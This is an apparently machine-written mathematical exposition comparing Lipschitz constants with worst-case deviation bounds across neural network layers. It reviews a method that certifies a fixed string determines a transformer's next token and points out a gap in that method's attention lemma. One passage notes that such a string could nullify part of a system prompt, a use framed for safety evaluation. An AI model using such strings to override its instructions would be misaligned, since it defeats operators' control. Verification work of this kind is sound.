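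A convolutional layer is a linear layer that applies the same few weights, called a kernel, at every position of a signal or image. In the infinity-norm, its Lipschitz constant is the sum of the absolute weights that feed one output. For a kernel with weights 1, 1 and −1, the constant is 3. If the inputs are between 0 and 1, the outputs run from −1 to 2, so W is also 3. In the 2-norm, the constant for this kernel approaches √5 ≈ 2.24 as the signal gets longer, because a convolution only rescales and shifts a pure wave, and √5 is the largest rescaling over all frequencies.

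Image networks often follow convolutions with pooling, which shrinks the image. Average pooling is linear. For max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the 2-norm Lipschitz constant is at most √M if no input belongs to more than M windows. The constant is therefore at most 1 when the windows don't overlap.

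The embedding layer of a language model is linear too, but W is far easier to bound because the layer's inputs are one-hot vectors. Each token's embedding is one row of the embedding matrix. In the infinity-norm, W is therefore the largest difference between two entries in the same column, while the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. If the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and every entry is 1 or −1, the operator norm is 30,000, but W is at most 2.

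### Activation functions

ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its W is at most that of its input. W can be smaller because an entry that ranges from l to u before the ReLU ranges from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0) after it. For example, an entry between −3 and 1 has a range of 4 before the ReLU and 1 after it, and an entry that is always negative becomes constant. The Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't reflect either reduction.

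The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has outputs between 0 and 1, and tanh, a similar S-shaped curve, has outputs between −1 and 1. In the infinity-norm, W is therefore at most 1 for a sigmoid layer and at most 2 for a tanh layer, whatever the domain, and it equals these limits when the inputs can be any numbers. The derivative of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is the output, which is at most 1/4. The largest slope of tanh is 1. Multiplying the input of a sigmoid by 1,000 raises its Lipschitz constant to 250 but leaves the limit on W at 1.

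Luo and colleagues note that earlier papers gave the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, four times the correct value. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this error would make the product of the constants 4¹⁰, or about a million, times too large.

Both curves always rise, so the exact range on an interval is the difference between the outputs at its two ends. This fails for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13 in Luo and colleagues' table. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. Between −2 and 0, its end values differ by only 0.05, so checking just the ends would underestimate W by a factor of more than three.

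### Softmax and hard selection

Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every p-norm, as Nair proved in 2025. Many earlier papers assumed 1, and one reported 1/4. Any certificate based on 1/4 would have been unsound.

The proof starts from the matrix of derivatives. If s is the vector of softmax outputs, the derivative of sᵢ with respect to its own score is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), and with respect to another score j it is −sᵢsⱼ. The outputs add up to 1, so the absolute values in row i add up to

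sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) = 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ 1/2.

The matrix is symmetric, so its column sums obey the same limit. This settles the infinity-norm and the 1-norm. For the others, Nair uses the general form of the inequality above,

‖A‖ₚ ≤ ‖A‖₁^(1/p) · ‖A‖∞^(1−1/p),

whose right-hand side is at most 1/2 when both norms are. No smaller constant works. In the 1-norm and infinity-norm, the derivative matrix has norm 1/2 whenever one output is exactly 1/2. In the norms between them, with more than two scores, it only approaches 1/2, as two scores stay equal and the rest fall towards minus infinity. Nair also got within 0.001 of the limit by perturbing the attention scores of trained language models, so the worst case isn't only a mathematical curiosity.

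Some applications multiply every score by a number λ, the inverse temperature, before applying softmax. A larger λ concentrates the weights on the highest scores. The Lipschitz constant becomes λ/2, but the outputs still lie between 0 and 1 and can approach both, so W in the infinity-norm stays 1. As λ grows without limit, softmax approaches hard selection, which gives a weight of 1 to the top entry and 0 to the rest, and has an infinite Lipschitz constant but a W of 1.

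If the scores are bounded, a direct calculation can improve on both constants. The weight on entry i is largest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum, and smallest in the reverse case. With 30,000 scores, each between −1 and 1, the largest possible weight is about 0.000246 and the smallest about 0.0000045, so W is about 0.00024. The scores are at most 2 apart, so the Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 1, which is no better than the limit that holds for all scores.

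### Layer normalization

Consider the usual kind of layer normalization, which acts on each token's vector separately, and take the learned scale to be 1 and the learned shift to be 0. For a vector x with d entries, let y be x with the mean of its entries subtracted from each entry. The variance is ‖y‖²/d in the 2-norm, and the output is

N(x) = y / √(‖y‖²/d + ε).

Subtracting the mean never lengthens the difference between two vectors, so only the division can. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives its matrix of derivatives with respect to y:

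(1/√(variance + ε)) · (I − yyᵀ/(‖y‖² + dε)),

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in the second bracket leaves any vector perpendicular to y unchanged and shrinks y itself, so its norm is at most 1. The derivative therefore has norm at most 1/√(variance + ε), which is at most 1/√ε. When all the entries of x are equal, y is zero and the derivative really does stretch some directions by 1/√ε. So Lip = 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common choice ε = 0.00001.

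Published constants for layer normalization differ. Brown and colleagues give 2/√ε because they bound the two terms of the derivative separately and add the bounds, although the second term is subtracted from the first. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives √d/√ε because it adds ε to the squared length of y instead of to the variance. This defines a different layer, whose constant is 22.6 times 1/√ε when d = 512.

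An appendix to *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves a finite bound in the infinity-norm and describes it as loose. Ye (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, obtains d/√ε for unit scale, or about 162,000 with these numbers. Converting the 2-norm constant gives a tighter bound of √d/√ε, or about 7,200, because changing the norm introduces a factor of √d on the inputs and none on the outputs.

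W needs much less work. The length of the output is

‖N(x)‖ = √d · ‖y‖ / √(‖y‖² + dε),

which is always less than √d. By the triangle inequality, any two outputs are less than 2√d apart. If x can be any vector, this limit is also the supremum, because the outputs for y and −y point in opposite directions and their lengths approach √d as y grows.

Suppose d = 512, ε = 0.00001 and the inputs lie in a ball of radius 10. The direct bound is 2√512 ≈ 45. The Lipschitz bound is the Lipschitz constant, 316, times the ball's diameter, 20, or about 6,300. The true W is within about 0.001 of the direct bound, so nearly all of the difference between the two bounds is overestimation by the Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz bound is better only if the inputs are less than 2√(dε) ≈ 0.14 apart.

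The derivative has a norm of about 1 at a token whose entries have a variance of 1. The norm comes near the Lipschitz constant of 316 only at very unusual tokens, whose entries are almost equal. There, a small change can turn y to point in a new direction, and the division magnifies that change. With ε = 0 the Lipschitz constant would be infinite, since arbitrarily small vectors y and −y would have outputs 2√d apart. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) therefore requires either a positive ε or an assumption that the inputs to normalization stay away from zero, while bounding W requires neither.

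RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean, but the same argument gives the same two constants. After training, batch normalization uses a fixed mean and variance for each coordinate, so it is a linear layer. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism* gives its Lipschitz constant as the largest value of |γᵢ|/√(σᵢ² + ε), where γᵢ is the learned scale and σᵢ² the stored variance of coordinate i. The layer's W is infinite on unbounded inputs because the mean and variance don't change with the input, so a large input stays large.

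Stambler and colleagues' model normalizes each coordinate across the n positions of the text, so n takes the place of d, and each output entry lies between −√(n−1) and √(n−1). This is because the entries of y add up to zero. The entries other than yᵢ therefore add up to −yᵢ, and their squares add up to at least yᵢ²/(n−1), so yᵢ² is at most (n−1)/n of the squared length of y. For a text of 500 tokens, the range of any entry is below 2√499 ≈ 45.

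### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs

Kim and colleagues proved in 2020 that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm if the tokens can be arbitrary vectors. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let the tokens be x₁, …, x_N, and let the attention score between tokens i and j be a·xᵢ·xⱼ, where a is a nonzero constant that combines the query and key weights. The output at token i is the average of all the tokens, weighted by the softmax of token i's scores.

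At xᵢ = 0, every score is zero, so every weight is 1/N. The derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ at this point is

a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

The tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the derivative has no upper limit. When xᵢ moves slightly away from zero, its score with a distant token changes quickly, and the weights shift towards or away from that token, which changes the average by a large amount. The derivative is still unbounded if bias terms are added to the queries and keys. Kim and colleagues suggest that training may become unstable when some tokens are near zero and others are large. They propose L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between the query and the key, and prove that its Lipschitz constant is finite.

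Standard attention does have a finite constant on bounded inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, consider n tokens, each of length at most R, and prove that in the 2-norm

Lip ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here V is the value matrix, and A, which determines the scores, combines the query and key matrices with the scaling factor. With n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, the bound also holds for masked attention, in which each token's output depends only on that token and those before it. For large R, the bound grows like R²√n, while an earlier bound in Luo and colleagues' review grows like n².

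The factor of √n cannot be avoided at realistic text lengths. When V is the identity, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n−1)/2 unless n is greater than 1 + e^(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. They found that γR² is between about 100 and 1,000 in the language models GPT-2 and BERT, so n would have to exceed 10⁸⁶ tokens for the exception to apply. They also give a bound that doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially in R². With R = 10 and ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, it is about 2 × 10⁸⁹, which is smaller than the √n bound only for texts longer than 10¹⁷⁰ tokens.

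The R² comes from exceptional inputs. When almost any arrangement of tokens is scaled up, each token soon gives nearly all its weight to one other token, so small changes hardly affect the weights. Castin and colleagues prove that the local Lipschitz constant at such inputs settles at no more than ‖V‖√n. But a certificate must also cover the exceptional inputs.

### An attention head returns an average

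The output of an attention head at any token is a weighted average of value vectors, and averaging never increases the worst-case deviation. If S is the set of all value vectors that can occur at any position of any input in the domain, then

W(head) ≤ diameter(S).

This bound doesn't include the queries, the keys or the length of the text. It is exact if the domain allows every token to be the same and position doesn't affect the values, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector.

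Two tokens are enough to show how far apart the two measures can be. Let x₁ and x₂ be numbers between −R and R, and let the query, key and value maps all leave their input unchanged. The output at token 1 is

f(x₁, x₂) = (e^(x₁²)·x₁ + e^(x₁x₂)·x₂) / (e^(x₁²) + e^(x₁x₂)).

The output always lies between x₁ and x₂. It equals R when both tokens are R and −R when both are −R, so W = 2R.

To find the derivative with respect to x₁ at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = R, note that the numerator there is R and its derivative is 1 + R², while the denominator is 2 and its derivative is R. The quotient rule gives

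(2(1 + R²) − R²)/4 = 1/2 + R²/4,

in agreement with the formula of Kim and colleagues, since 0 and R have a variance of R²/4. For R = 10, this is 25.5. The domain has a diameter of 20 in the infinity-norm, so even with the exact Lipschitz constant, the Lipschitz route can't give a bound below 25.5 × 20 = 510. The true W is 20.

Almost all of the steepness is near x₁ = 0. With x₂ held at 10, the output rises from about −1 to almost 10 as x₁ goes from −1 to 1, and at x₁ = 1 the derivative is only about 0.009. The output switches quickly from one token to the other just once, but the Lipschitz constant applies the steepest slope of that switch to the entire domain.

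A general-purpose bound makes the gap wider. For these two tokens, Castin and colleagues' formula bounds the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm by 520. Multiplying this by the diameter of the square, 28.3, gives a bound of about 14,700 on W for the two outputs together. The true value of W is 28.3, because each output has a range of 20.

Transformers usually normalize tokens just before attention, which limits R. With unit scale and d = 512, every token vector has length less than √512 ≈ 22.6. If ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are both 1 and the text has 100 tokens, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 17,800 and a bound of about 8 million on the combined deviation of all 100 outputs. The averaging argument shows that each output moves by at most about 45, and all 100 together by at most about 450.

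The averaging argument also covers cross-attention, in which the tokens of one text draw on those of another. W is again at most the diameter of the set of values, which now come from the second text. Brown and colleagues prove a Lipschitz bound for cross-attention on bounded inputs, using 1 as the constant for softmax. Nair's constant would halve the part of their bound that comes from changes in the attention weights.

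The diameter bound ignores the attention weights, so it can be very loose when most of the text is fixed. If the free tokens can never receive more than a hundredth of the total weight, their own values can't move the average very far. Using this limit to tighten the bound requires bounds on the scores as well as the values.

### Where to use each measure

These results suggest bounding W directly at layers with bounded outputs and using Lip for the layers after them. Suppose a linear layer with Lipschitz constant 3 follows the normalization in the example above. Starting from the inputs, which have a diameter of 20, gives a bound of 20 × 316 × 3 ≈ 19,000. Starting from the normalized vectors gives 45 × 3 = 135. This second bound doesn't depend on the size of the input ball or on any earlier layers.

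Stambler and colleagues follow this rule by bounding W directly for the normalization and the attention heads, then using Lipschitz constants for the feed-forward block and the output matrix. The feed-forward block treats each token separately, so the only bound required from the earlier layers is on how far the query token's vector can move.

Which measure to bound first depends on the domain. If the inputs to the normalization layer were known to be within 0.01 of each other, its Lipschitz constant would bound the difference between its outputs by 3.2, which is much tighter than 45.

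Most transformers use residual connections, which add the output of each attention or feed-forward block to its input, so that a layer computes x + G(x). Even if G is bounded, this sum is bounded only if x is. The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(G), and its worst-case deviation is at most that of x plus that of G. Over many layers, the Lipschitz bounds multiply, while the deviation bounds add. For 24 blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 and a W of at most 100, the Lipschitz bound is 11²⁴, or about 10²⁵, and the deviation bound is 2,400 plus the deviation of the original embeddings.

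The deviations are finite because the usual design normalizes the input to every block. An attention block then averages bounded values, and a feed-forward block applies a function with a finite Lipschitz constant to vectors less than 2√d apart.

### A cap on the logits at any depth

Many language models, including GPT-2, normalize each token's vector one last time before the output matrix. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that normalization without ε produces outputs that lie on an ellipsoid. For RMSNorm, the learned scale alone determines that ellipsoid. A positive ε moves the outputs slightly inside it.

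Each logit is the dot product of the normalized vector with one row u of the output matrix, plus a constant. With unit scale, the normalized vector is shorter than √d, so the logit's range is at most 2√d·‖u‖, or about 45 for d = 512 and a row of length 1. With a learned scale γ, the bound becomes 2√d·‖γ⊙u‖, where γ⊙u is the entry-by-entry product. These bounds hold for any text of any length and for networks of any depth.

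By contrast, Stambler and colleagues say that using Lipschitz constants to extend their method to deeper models gives bounds too loose to be useful. The cap avoids that growth, but it is usually too loose as well. To prove the next token can't change, they require W to be less than half the peak-to-peak difference, which is the gap between the two largest logits on some input. Suppose every row has length 1 and the constants are zero. Two logits on the same input then differ by at most ‖u − u′‖·√512, and u − u′ has length at most 2. The gap is therefore at most about 45, and half of it is less than 23, so a cap of 45 can never pass the test.

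Large constants could in principle widen the gap. But the cap covers all possible texts, so a model that passed the test would have to produce the same next token after every text, which no useful language model does. A useful certificate has to restrict the domain, for instance by fixing most of the text, and show that the final vectors occupy only a small part of the region that normalization allows.

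### The layers compared

W in the table is for unrestricted inputs unless otherwise noted. The table uses the infinity-norm for W for the embedding, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and hard selection, and the 2-norm for both measures for layer normalization.

| Layer | Lipschitz constant | Worst-case deviation | Easier to bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or convolutional | Operator norm | Infinite, or an exact weighted row sum on a box in the infinity-norm | Lip, or either one on a box |
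| Embedding, on tokens | At most the operator norm, which adds up over the vocabulary | Largest range of any column | W |
| ReLU | 1 | At most that of its input | Lip |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | 1 | Either |
| Tanh | 1 | 2 | Either |
| Softmax with inverse temperature λ | λ/2 | 1 | W if λ is large |
| Hard selection | Infinite | 1 | W |
| Batch normalization after training | Largest scale divided by √(variance + ε) | Infinite | Lip |
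| Per-token layer normalization, unit scale | 1/√ε | 2√d | W |
| Attention head | Infinite, or up to order R²√n for n tokens of length at most R | At most the diameter of the set of possible values | W |
| Residual connection, x + G(x) | At most 1 + Lip(G) | At most W of x plus W of G | W in deep networks |

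## A proof that a fixed string determines a transformer's output

Stambler and colleagues restrict the domain by fixing most of the text. Every input starts with a fixed string, continues with a set number of free tokens, which can be anything in the vocabulary, and ends with a constant query token. The model predicts the next token from its output at the query token. If the prediction is the same for every choice of free tokens, they say the fixed string "overwhelms" the model.

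Stambler and colleagues suggest several uses for a proof that a fixed string determines a model's output. A string that overwhelms a model could stop part of its system prompt from having any effect, so finding one would matter in a safety evaluation. The proof could also show the limits of prompting. Suppose the fixed string states a problem and the free tokens are a prompt of a given length. If the model's answer is wrong and provably never changes, no prompt of that length can make the model solve the problem.

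The definition covers every free string up to a maximum length, but the algorithm handles only one total length at a time. A complete proof therefore requires one run for each permitted number of free tokens.

### The model

The model has one layer. It embeds the tokens, normalizes the embeddings once, and passes the result to three components in parallel: the attention heads, the feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) and the identity, which returns its input unchanged. It adds their outputs and multiplies the sum by the output matrix U. If z is the table of normalized vectors, then

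logits = U · (Attention(z) + MLP(z) + z),

where each term is the vector at the query token.

This design follows *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open language model that runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, mainly for speed. The model's developers intended the two blocks to share one normalization, but a coding oversight gave each its own. Stambler and colleagues use the intended version, and they add the normalized vector to the outputs of the two blocks, whereas GPT-NeoX adds the vector from before normalization.

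The parallel design makes the proof easier because, at the query token, the feed-forward block receives only that token's own normalized vector. If the block came after attention, its Lipschitz constant would also multiply the bound on the attention output.

The attention heads use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, attention scores then depend on the relative distance between tokens. The model has no causal mask, so tokens can attend to later ones. This does not change the attention output at the query token, which comes last and could attend to the whole text even with a mask.

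### Why half the gap is enough

The proof uses the following criterion. Let x₀ be any input in the domain, and let P be its peak-to-peak difference, the gap between its two largest logits. If the worst-case deviation W of the logits is less than P/2 in the infinity-norm, the same token has the largest logit on every input in the domain.

Let k be the top token on x₀ and j any other token. On x₀, the logit of k exceeds the logit of j by at least P. On another input, the logit of k can be lower by at most W and the logit of j higher by at most W, so k's logit still exceeds j's by at least P − 2W, which is positive.

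The half is needed because the two logits can move towards each other. Suppose the logits on x₀ are 10, 8 and 1, so P is 2. If W is 0.9, the first logit is always at least 9.1 and the second at most 8.9, so the prediction is always the first token. If W is 1.1, another input could have 8.9 and 9.1 as its first two logits, which would change the prediction to the second token even though W is less than P.

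The criterion needs only one suitable input, so trying several and keeping the one with the largest gap is valid. Finding the gap takes one run of the model per input, but proving an upper bound on W is hard.

### Separating the normalization from the tokens

The model normalizes each coordinate across all the positions in the text. For coordinate j, let μ be the mean of the embeddings' j-th entries and σ² their variance. If a token's embedding has j-th entry e, its normalized entry is

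B·e + S, where B = γ/√(σ² + ε) and S = β − μB.

Here γ and β are the learned scale and shift. B and S are the total scale and shift for the coordinate, and they depend on the whole text. (Stambler and colleagues call B the "blowup".)

This dependence would make the remaining steps very awkward, so the proof removes it by lifting, which here means allowing any permitted text to occur with any permitted B and S.

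The proof then requires ranges for B and S. The mean is lowest if every free token has the smallest j-th entry in the vocabulary, and highest if every free token has the largest. For example, if all the entries lie between −1 and 1 and 20 of the 500 tokens are free, the mean can vary by at most 20 × 2/500 = 0.08. A similar calculation bounds the variance. The free tokens have less influence on the mean and variance as the fixed string gets longer.

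The query token's embedding is constant, so its normalized vector changes only through B and S. Each entry changes by at most

|e|·(B_max − B_min) + (S_max − S_min).

W_q denotes the largest of these bounds. Stambler and colleagues take the maximum over every token in the vocabulary, which is valid but looser than necessary because the token at this position is always the same.

Lifting also discards the dependence between B and S. Suppose e is 5, μ is between 4.9 and 5.1, B is between 1 and 1.1, and β is 0. The normalized entry is (5 − μ)B, which lies between −0.11 and 0.11, a range of 0.22. But S alone ranges from −5.61 to −4.9, so the formula gives 5 × 0.1 + 0.71 = 1.21, more than five times the true range. Treating μ and B as separate variables, instead of S and B, would avoid this loss.

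### From attention scores to attention weights

An attention score is a sum of terms. Each term is the product of an entry of the query token's normalized vector, an entry of another token's normalized vector and a constant determined by the query and key matrices, the rotation for the two positions and the scaling factor. The ranges of B and S give an interval for each entry. The product of two numbers in known intervals is largest and smallest at endpoints of those intervals, so checking the four pairs of endpoints gives the range of each term. Adding these ranges gives a lower and an upper bound on the score. For a free position, the algorithm also takes the minimum and maximum over the vocabulary.

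The next step is to bound the total weight on the free tokens, φ. Let F be the sum of e^score over the fixed tokens, counting the query token among them, and let G be the same sum over the free tokens. Softmax gives φ = G/(F + G), which rises with G and falls with F. Therefore

G_min/(F_max + G_min) ≤ φ ≤ G_max/(F_min + G_max).

The fixed tokens have the remaining weight, 1 − φ.

Suppose that 480 fixed tokens have scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and 20 free tokens have scores between −1 and 1. Then F is between 291 and 791, and G is between 7.4 and 54.4, so φ is between 0.009 and 0.157. The free tokens make up 4% of the text, but the proof has to account for them receiving up to 16% of the weight.

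### Bounding an attention head

A head's output is the weighted sum of the fixed tokens' value vectors plus the weighted sum of the free tokens' value vectors. Stambler and colleagues derive a bound with three terms:

W(head) ≤ (φ_max − φ_min)·c_fixed + 2φ_max·c_free + (1 − φ_min)·‖V‖·δ.

Here c_fixed is the largest absolute entry in any fixed token's value vector, c_free is the largest such entry for any token in the vocabulary, V is the value matrix, and δ is the most that a change in normalization can alter an entry of a fixed token's normalized vector. The paper's proof supports this bound line by line, except for one faulty step in the first term. The printed lemma differs from this bound in two places.

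The first term accounts for changes in the total weight on the fixed tokens. The second accounts for the free tokens' contribution, which has no entry larger than φ_max·c_free on any input. The contributions could have opposite signs on two inputs, so this term includes a factor of 2. The third term accounts for changes in the fixed tokens' values, which the free tokens can alter through the normalization even if the free tokens receive almost no attention.

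A model with several heads joins their outputs end to end. In the infinity-norm, the worst-case deviation of the joined vector is the largest of the heads' deviations, so extra heads don't add to the bound.

### Adding up the components

The feed-forward block has an ordinary Lipschitz constant, and its input at the query token varies by at most W_q. The identity's output varies by at most W_q as well. The triangle inequality and the composition rule then give

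W(logits) ≤ Lip(U)·(W(attention) + Lip(MLP)·W_q + W_q).

Suppose that Lip(U) is 10, Lip(MLP) is 4, W(attention) is 0.05 and W_q is 0.02. The bound is 10 × (0.05 + 0.08 + 0.02) = 1.5, so the criterion requires a gap of more than 3. If the model added the vector from before normalization, as GPT-NeoX does, the identity term (0.02) would be zero because the query token's embedding never changes, and the required gap would be more than 2.6.

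Lipschitz constants suit the feed-forward block and the output matrix because the free tokens can only slightly change their input vectors. Attention needs the direct bound because replacing a free token changes attention's input a lot, even though the head may give that token very little weight.

The first algorithm in the paper computes this bound, runs the model on one input from the domain to find P, and returns "Overwhelmed" if the bound is below P/2. Otherwise it returns "Inconclusive", because the bound may be loose and the prediction may still be constant. Stambler and colleagues state that the time and memory required grow roughly as the square of the number of fixed tokens plus the cube of the number of free tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors.

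The final test would be more sensitive if it bounded the change in the difference between two logits, rather than the change in each logit separately. The current criterion allows for one logit falling by W while another rises by W, but many changes to the final vector move both logits in the same direction. Suppose the rows of U for the top token and a rival are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and each entry of the final vector varies by at most 0.1. Each logit can vary by 0.4, so the criterion requires a gap of more than 0.8. But the difference between the logits depends only on the difference between the rows, (0, 2), and varies by at most 0.2, so a gap of more than 0.2 is enough to keep the top token's logit above this rival's. The new test must be repeated for every rival, but it never requires a larger gap than the original criterion.

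### When only the order of the free tokens can change

The second algorithm handles a smaller domain, in which the free tokens are a given collection that can appear in any order. This often allows a proof with a much shorter fixed string. Stambler and colleagues give the example of two lines of code, "a = 1" and "b = a + 1", which could appear in either order. If a model provably gives the same output for both orders, its output does not depend on whether "a" is defined before it is used.

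Reordering the tokens doesn't change the mean or variance of any coordinate, so B and S are constants and lifting is unnecessary. The query token's normalized vector is constant too, which makes W_q zero and removes the feed-forward and identity terms. The remaining bound is

W(logits) ≤ Lip(U)·W(attention).

Token order can affect the output only through the rotations in RoPE. Without them, each token would have the same score and value at every position, so the weighted average would be the same for every ordering.

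The fixed tokens' scores are now constant, so F is a single number, and only G remains to be bounded. The simplest method is to choose the best free token for each position separately and add up the results. The resulting bound is valid, but it may use the same token in several positions. A linear program, which optimizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, prevents this. Let g(p, t) be e^score for free token t at position p, and let x(p, t) be the fraction of token t assigned to position p. The program maximizes

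Σ g(p, t)·x(p, t), over all positions p and tokens t,

where every x(p, t) is at least 0, the fractions at each position add up to 1, and the fractions of each token add up to 1. Minimizing the same sum gives G_min. If a word occurs twice among the free tokens, the program treats the two copies as separate tokens.

For example, suppose there are two free tokens, a and b, and g has these values:

| Position | Token a | Token b |
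|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

The simple method uses a in both positions for the maximum, 5 + 4 = 9, and b in both for the minimum, 1 + 2 = 3. But only two orderings are possible, with sums 5 + 2 = 7 and 1 + 4 = 5, and the linear program finds these as the maximum and minimum. If F is 93, the range of φ narrows from 0.031–0.088 to 0.051–0.070, a third of its original width.

The linear program finds the exact values of G_max and G_min, although Stambler and colleagues present it as a relaxation because fractional assignments don't correspond to any real text. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, every table of fractions that satisfies the constraints is a weighted average of real orderings, and a weighted average can't score better than the best of them. Finding the best ordering is the assignment problem, which standard methods solve in time proportional to the cube of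 the number of tokens.

The weights can also be combined with the diameter bound for attention. Let a be the weighted average of the fixed tokens' values, which is constant in this version, and let b be the weighted average of the free tokens' values. The head's output is

(1 − φ)·a + φ·b = a + φ·(b − a).

Since φ is at most φ_max, every output lies in a copy of the region spanned by a and the free values, shrunk towards a by the factor φ_max. Therefore

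W(head) ≤ φ_max · (diameter of the set containing a and the free values).

Suppose every value vector in the example has one entry, equal to 0.9 for one free token, 1.1 for the other and 1 for every fixed token. The first two terms of the earlier bound come to 0.019 × 1 + 2 × 0.070 × 1.1 = 0.173. The new bound, the shrunken diameter, is 0.070 × 0.2 = 0.014. It is smaller because it depends only on how much the values differ, whereas the earlier bound depends on how large they are.

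According to the printed theorem, the second algorithm bounds W over every choice of free tokens, but the proof covers only reorderings of one collection of tokens.

### A gap in the attention lemma

Stambler and colleagues posted their latest revision in May 2025, and their institute's publication page lists no correction. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), which discusses overwhelming, describes their work as algorithms that detect it rigorously. The problems below come from a new check of the printed proof, not from published criticism.

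The main problem is in the first term of the bound on a head. Let wᵢ and wᵢ′ be the weights on fixed token i for two inputs, and let vᵢ be its value vector, with the normalization held constant for now. The fixed tokens' contribution changes by the sum of (wᵢ − wᵢ′)·vᵢ. The triangle inequality bounds this by the sum of |wᵢ − wᵢ′|·‖vᵢ‖. The printed proof omits the absolute value signs and then bounds the sum by the change in the fixed tokens' total weight. This is wrong because weight can move from one fixed token to another without changing the total.

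A counterexample to the bound needs only two fixed tokens. Suppose all other tokens have negligible weight, and the scores of these two move from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Their weights change from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.73 and 0.27, but the total stays near 1. If their values are 1 and −1, the head's output rises from 0 to 0.46. The first term of the bound allows for almost no change, and the second is negligible because the free tokens have so little weight.

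Fixed tokens' scores change only when the normalization changes, so δ must be positive here, and so is the third term. But the third term can be far too small, because large query and key weights can turn a small δ into a large change in the scores. Suppose each score is 100 times the product of the first entry of the query token's normalized vector and the second entry of the other token's. The second entries of the two fixed tokens are 1 and 0. If the query token's first entry moves from 0 to 0.01, the scores move from (0, 0) to (1, 0). With δ = 0.01 and ‖V‖ = 1, the third term allows for a change of 0.01, but the output changes by 0.46.

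The general algorithm can therefore return a bound that is too low, and its "Overwhelmed" verdict is not a proof as it stands. An extra term repairs it. Suppose no fixed token's score can vary by more than s. Between two inputs, each e^score then changes by a factor between e⁻ˢ and eˢ. For any group of fixed tokens, the ratio of its weight to the weight of the other fixed tokens therefore changes by a factor of at most e²ˢ. It follows that the group's share of the fixed weight changes by at most tanh(s/2). Adding

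tanh(s/2) · (diameter of the fixed tokens' values)

to the bound covers any movement of weight among them. For the two tokens above, s is 1 and the diameter is 2, so the term is 0.92. The output would change by exactly this amount if the scores moved from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

The algorithm already computes the ranges of the scores, so the repair takes little extra work, but it could make the bound much weaker. In the earlier example, the scores of the 480 fixed tokens also had a range of 1, so the extra term would be 0.46 times the diameter of the fixed values. A longer fixed string would reduce this term by narrowing the ranges of B and S.

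The same step is sound in the permutation version. There, B, S, the query token's vector, and the fixed tokens' vectors and positions are all constant. Every fixed score is therefore constant, and each fixed token always receives the same share of the total fixed weight. If the total falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the weight on each fixed token falls by the same proportion. The differences wᵢ − wᵢ′ all have the same sign, so the absolute values can be left out. The experiments use this version, so the gap doesn't affect their results.

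### Differences between the lemma and its proof

The printed lemma doesn't match its proof. The lemma's first term uses the fixed tokens' normalized vectors instead of their value vectors, which leaves out the value matrix V. The proof includes V until its last line. The printed term also has a factor of 2 that the derivation doesn't need, so if V multiplies every entry by 10, the term is five times too small.

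In the last term, the lemma multiplies by the largest possible weight on the free tokens, φ_max, while the proof multiplies by the largest possible weight on the fixed tokens, 1 − φ_min. The proof's factor is correct. Suppose the free tokens never have more than 0.01 of the weight but can change the normalization enough to move every fixed token's value by 0.1 in the same direction. The head's output can then move by about 0.1, but with ‖V‖ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the lemma's last term allows for only 0.001.

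The first version Stambler and colleagues posted has the same mismatches. The error in the last term doesn't affect the permutation version, where δ is zero, but the missing V does, because the permutation lemma also omits it. This omission doesn't affect the experimental certificates if the software used the value vectors, as the proof does. If it used the printed formula, the certificates would need recomputing.

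There are also smaller slips that could mislead anyone who writes their own implementation:

- The printed range for the shift S omits the minus sign and the learned shift β. The width of the range is still correct, but the attention scores depend on S itself.
- The model divides attention scores by √(d/H), where d is the embedding dimension and H the number of heads. The general algorithm divides by √d, which makes the scores 2.8 times too small if there are eight heads. The printed linear program doesn't divide at all.
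- The linear program's formula puts the sum over tokens inside the exponential. The sum has to be outside for the program to describe an assignment of tokens to positions.
- The routine for bounding a score from below actually bounds it from above, and vice versa.

None of these affects the method itself.

### With the usual layer normalization

Most transformers normalize each token's vector separately. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) defines this form of normalization, which goes back to *Layer Normalization* (2016).

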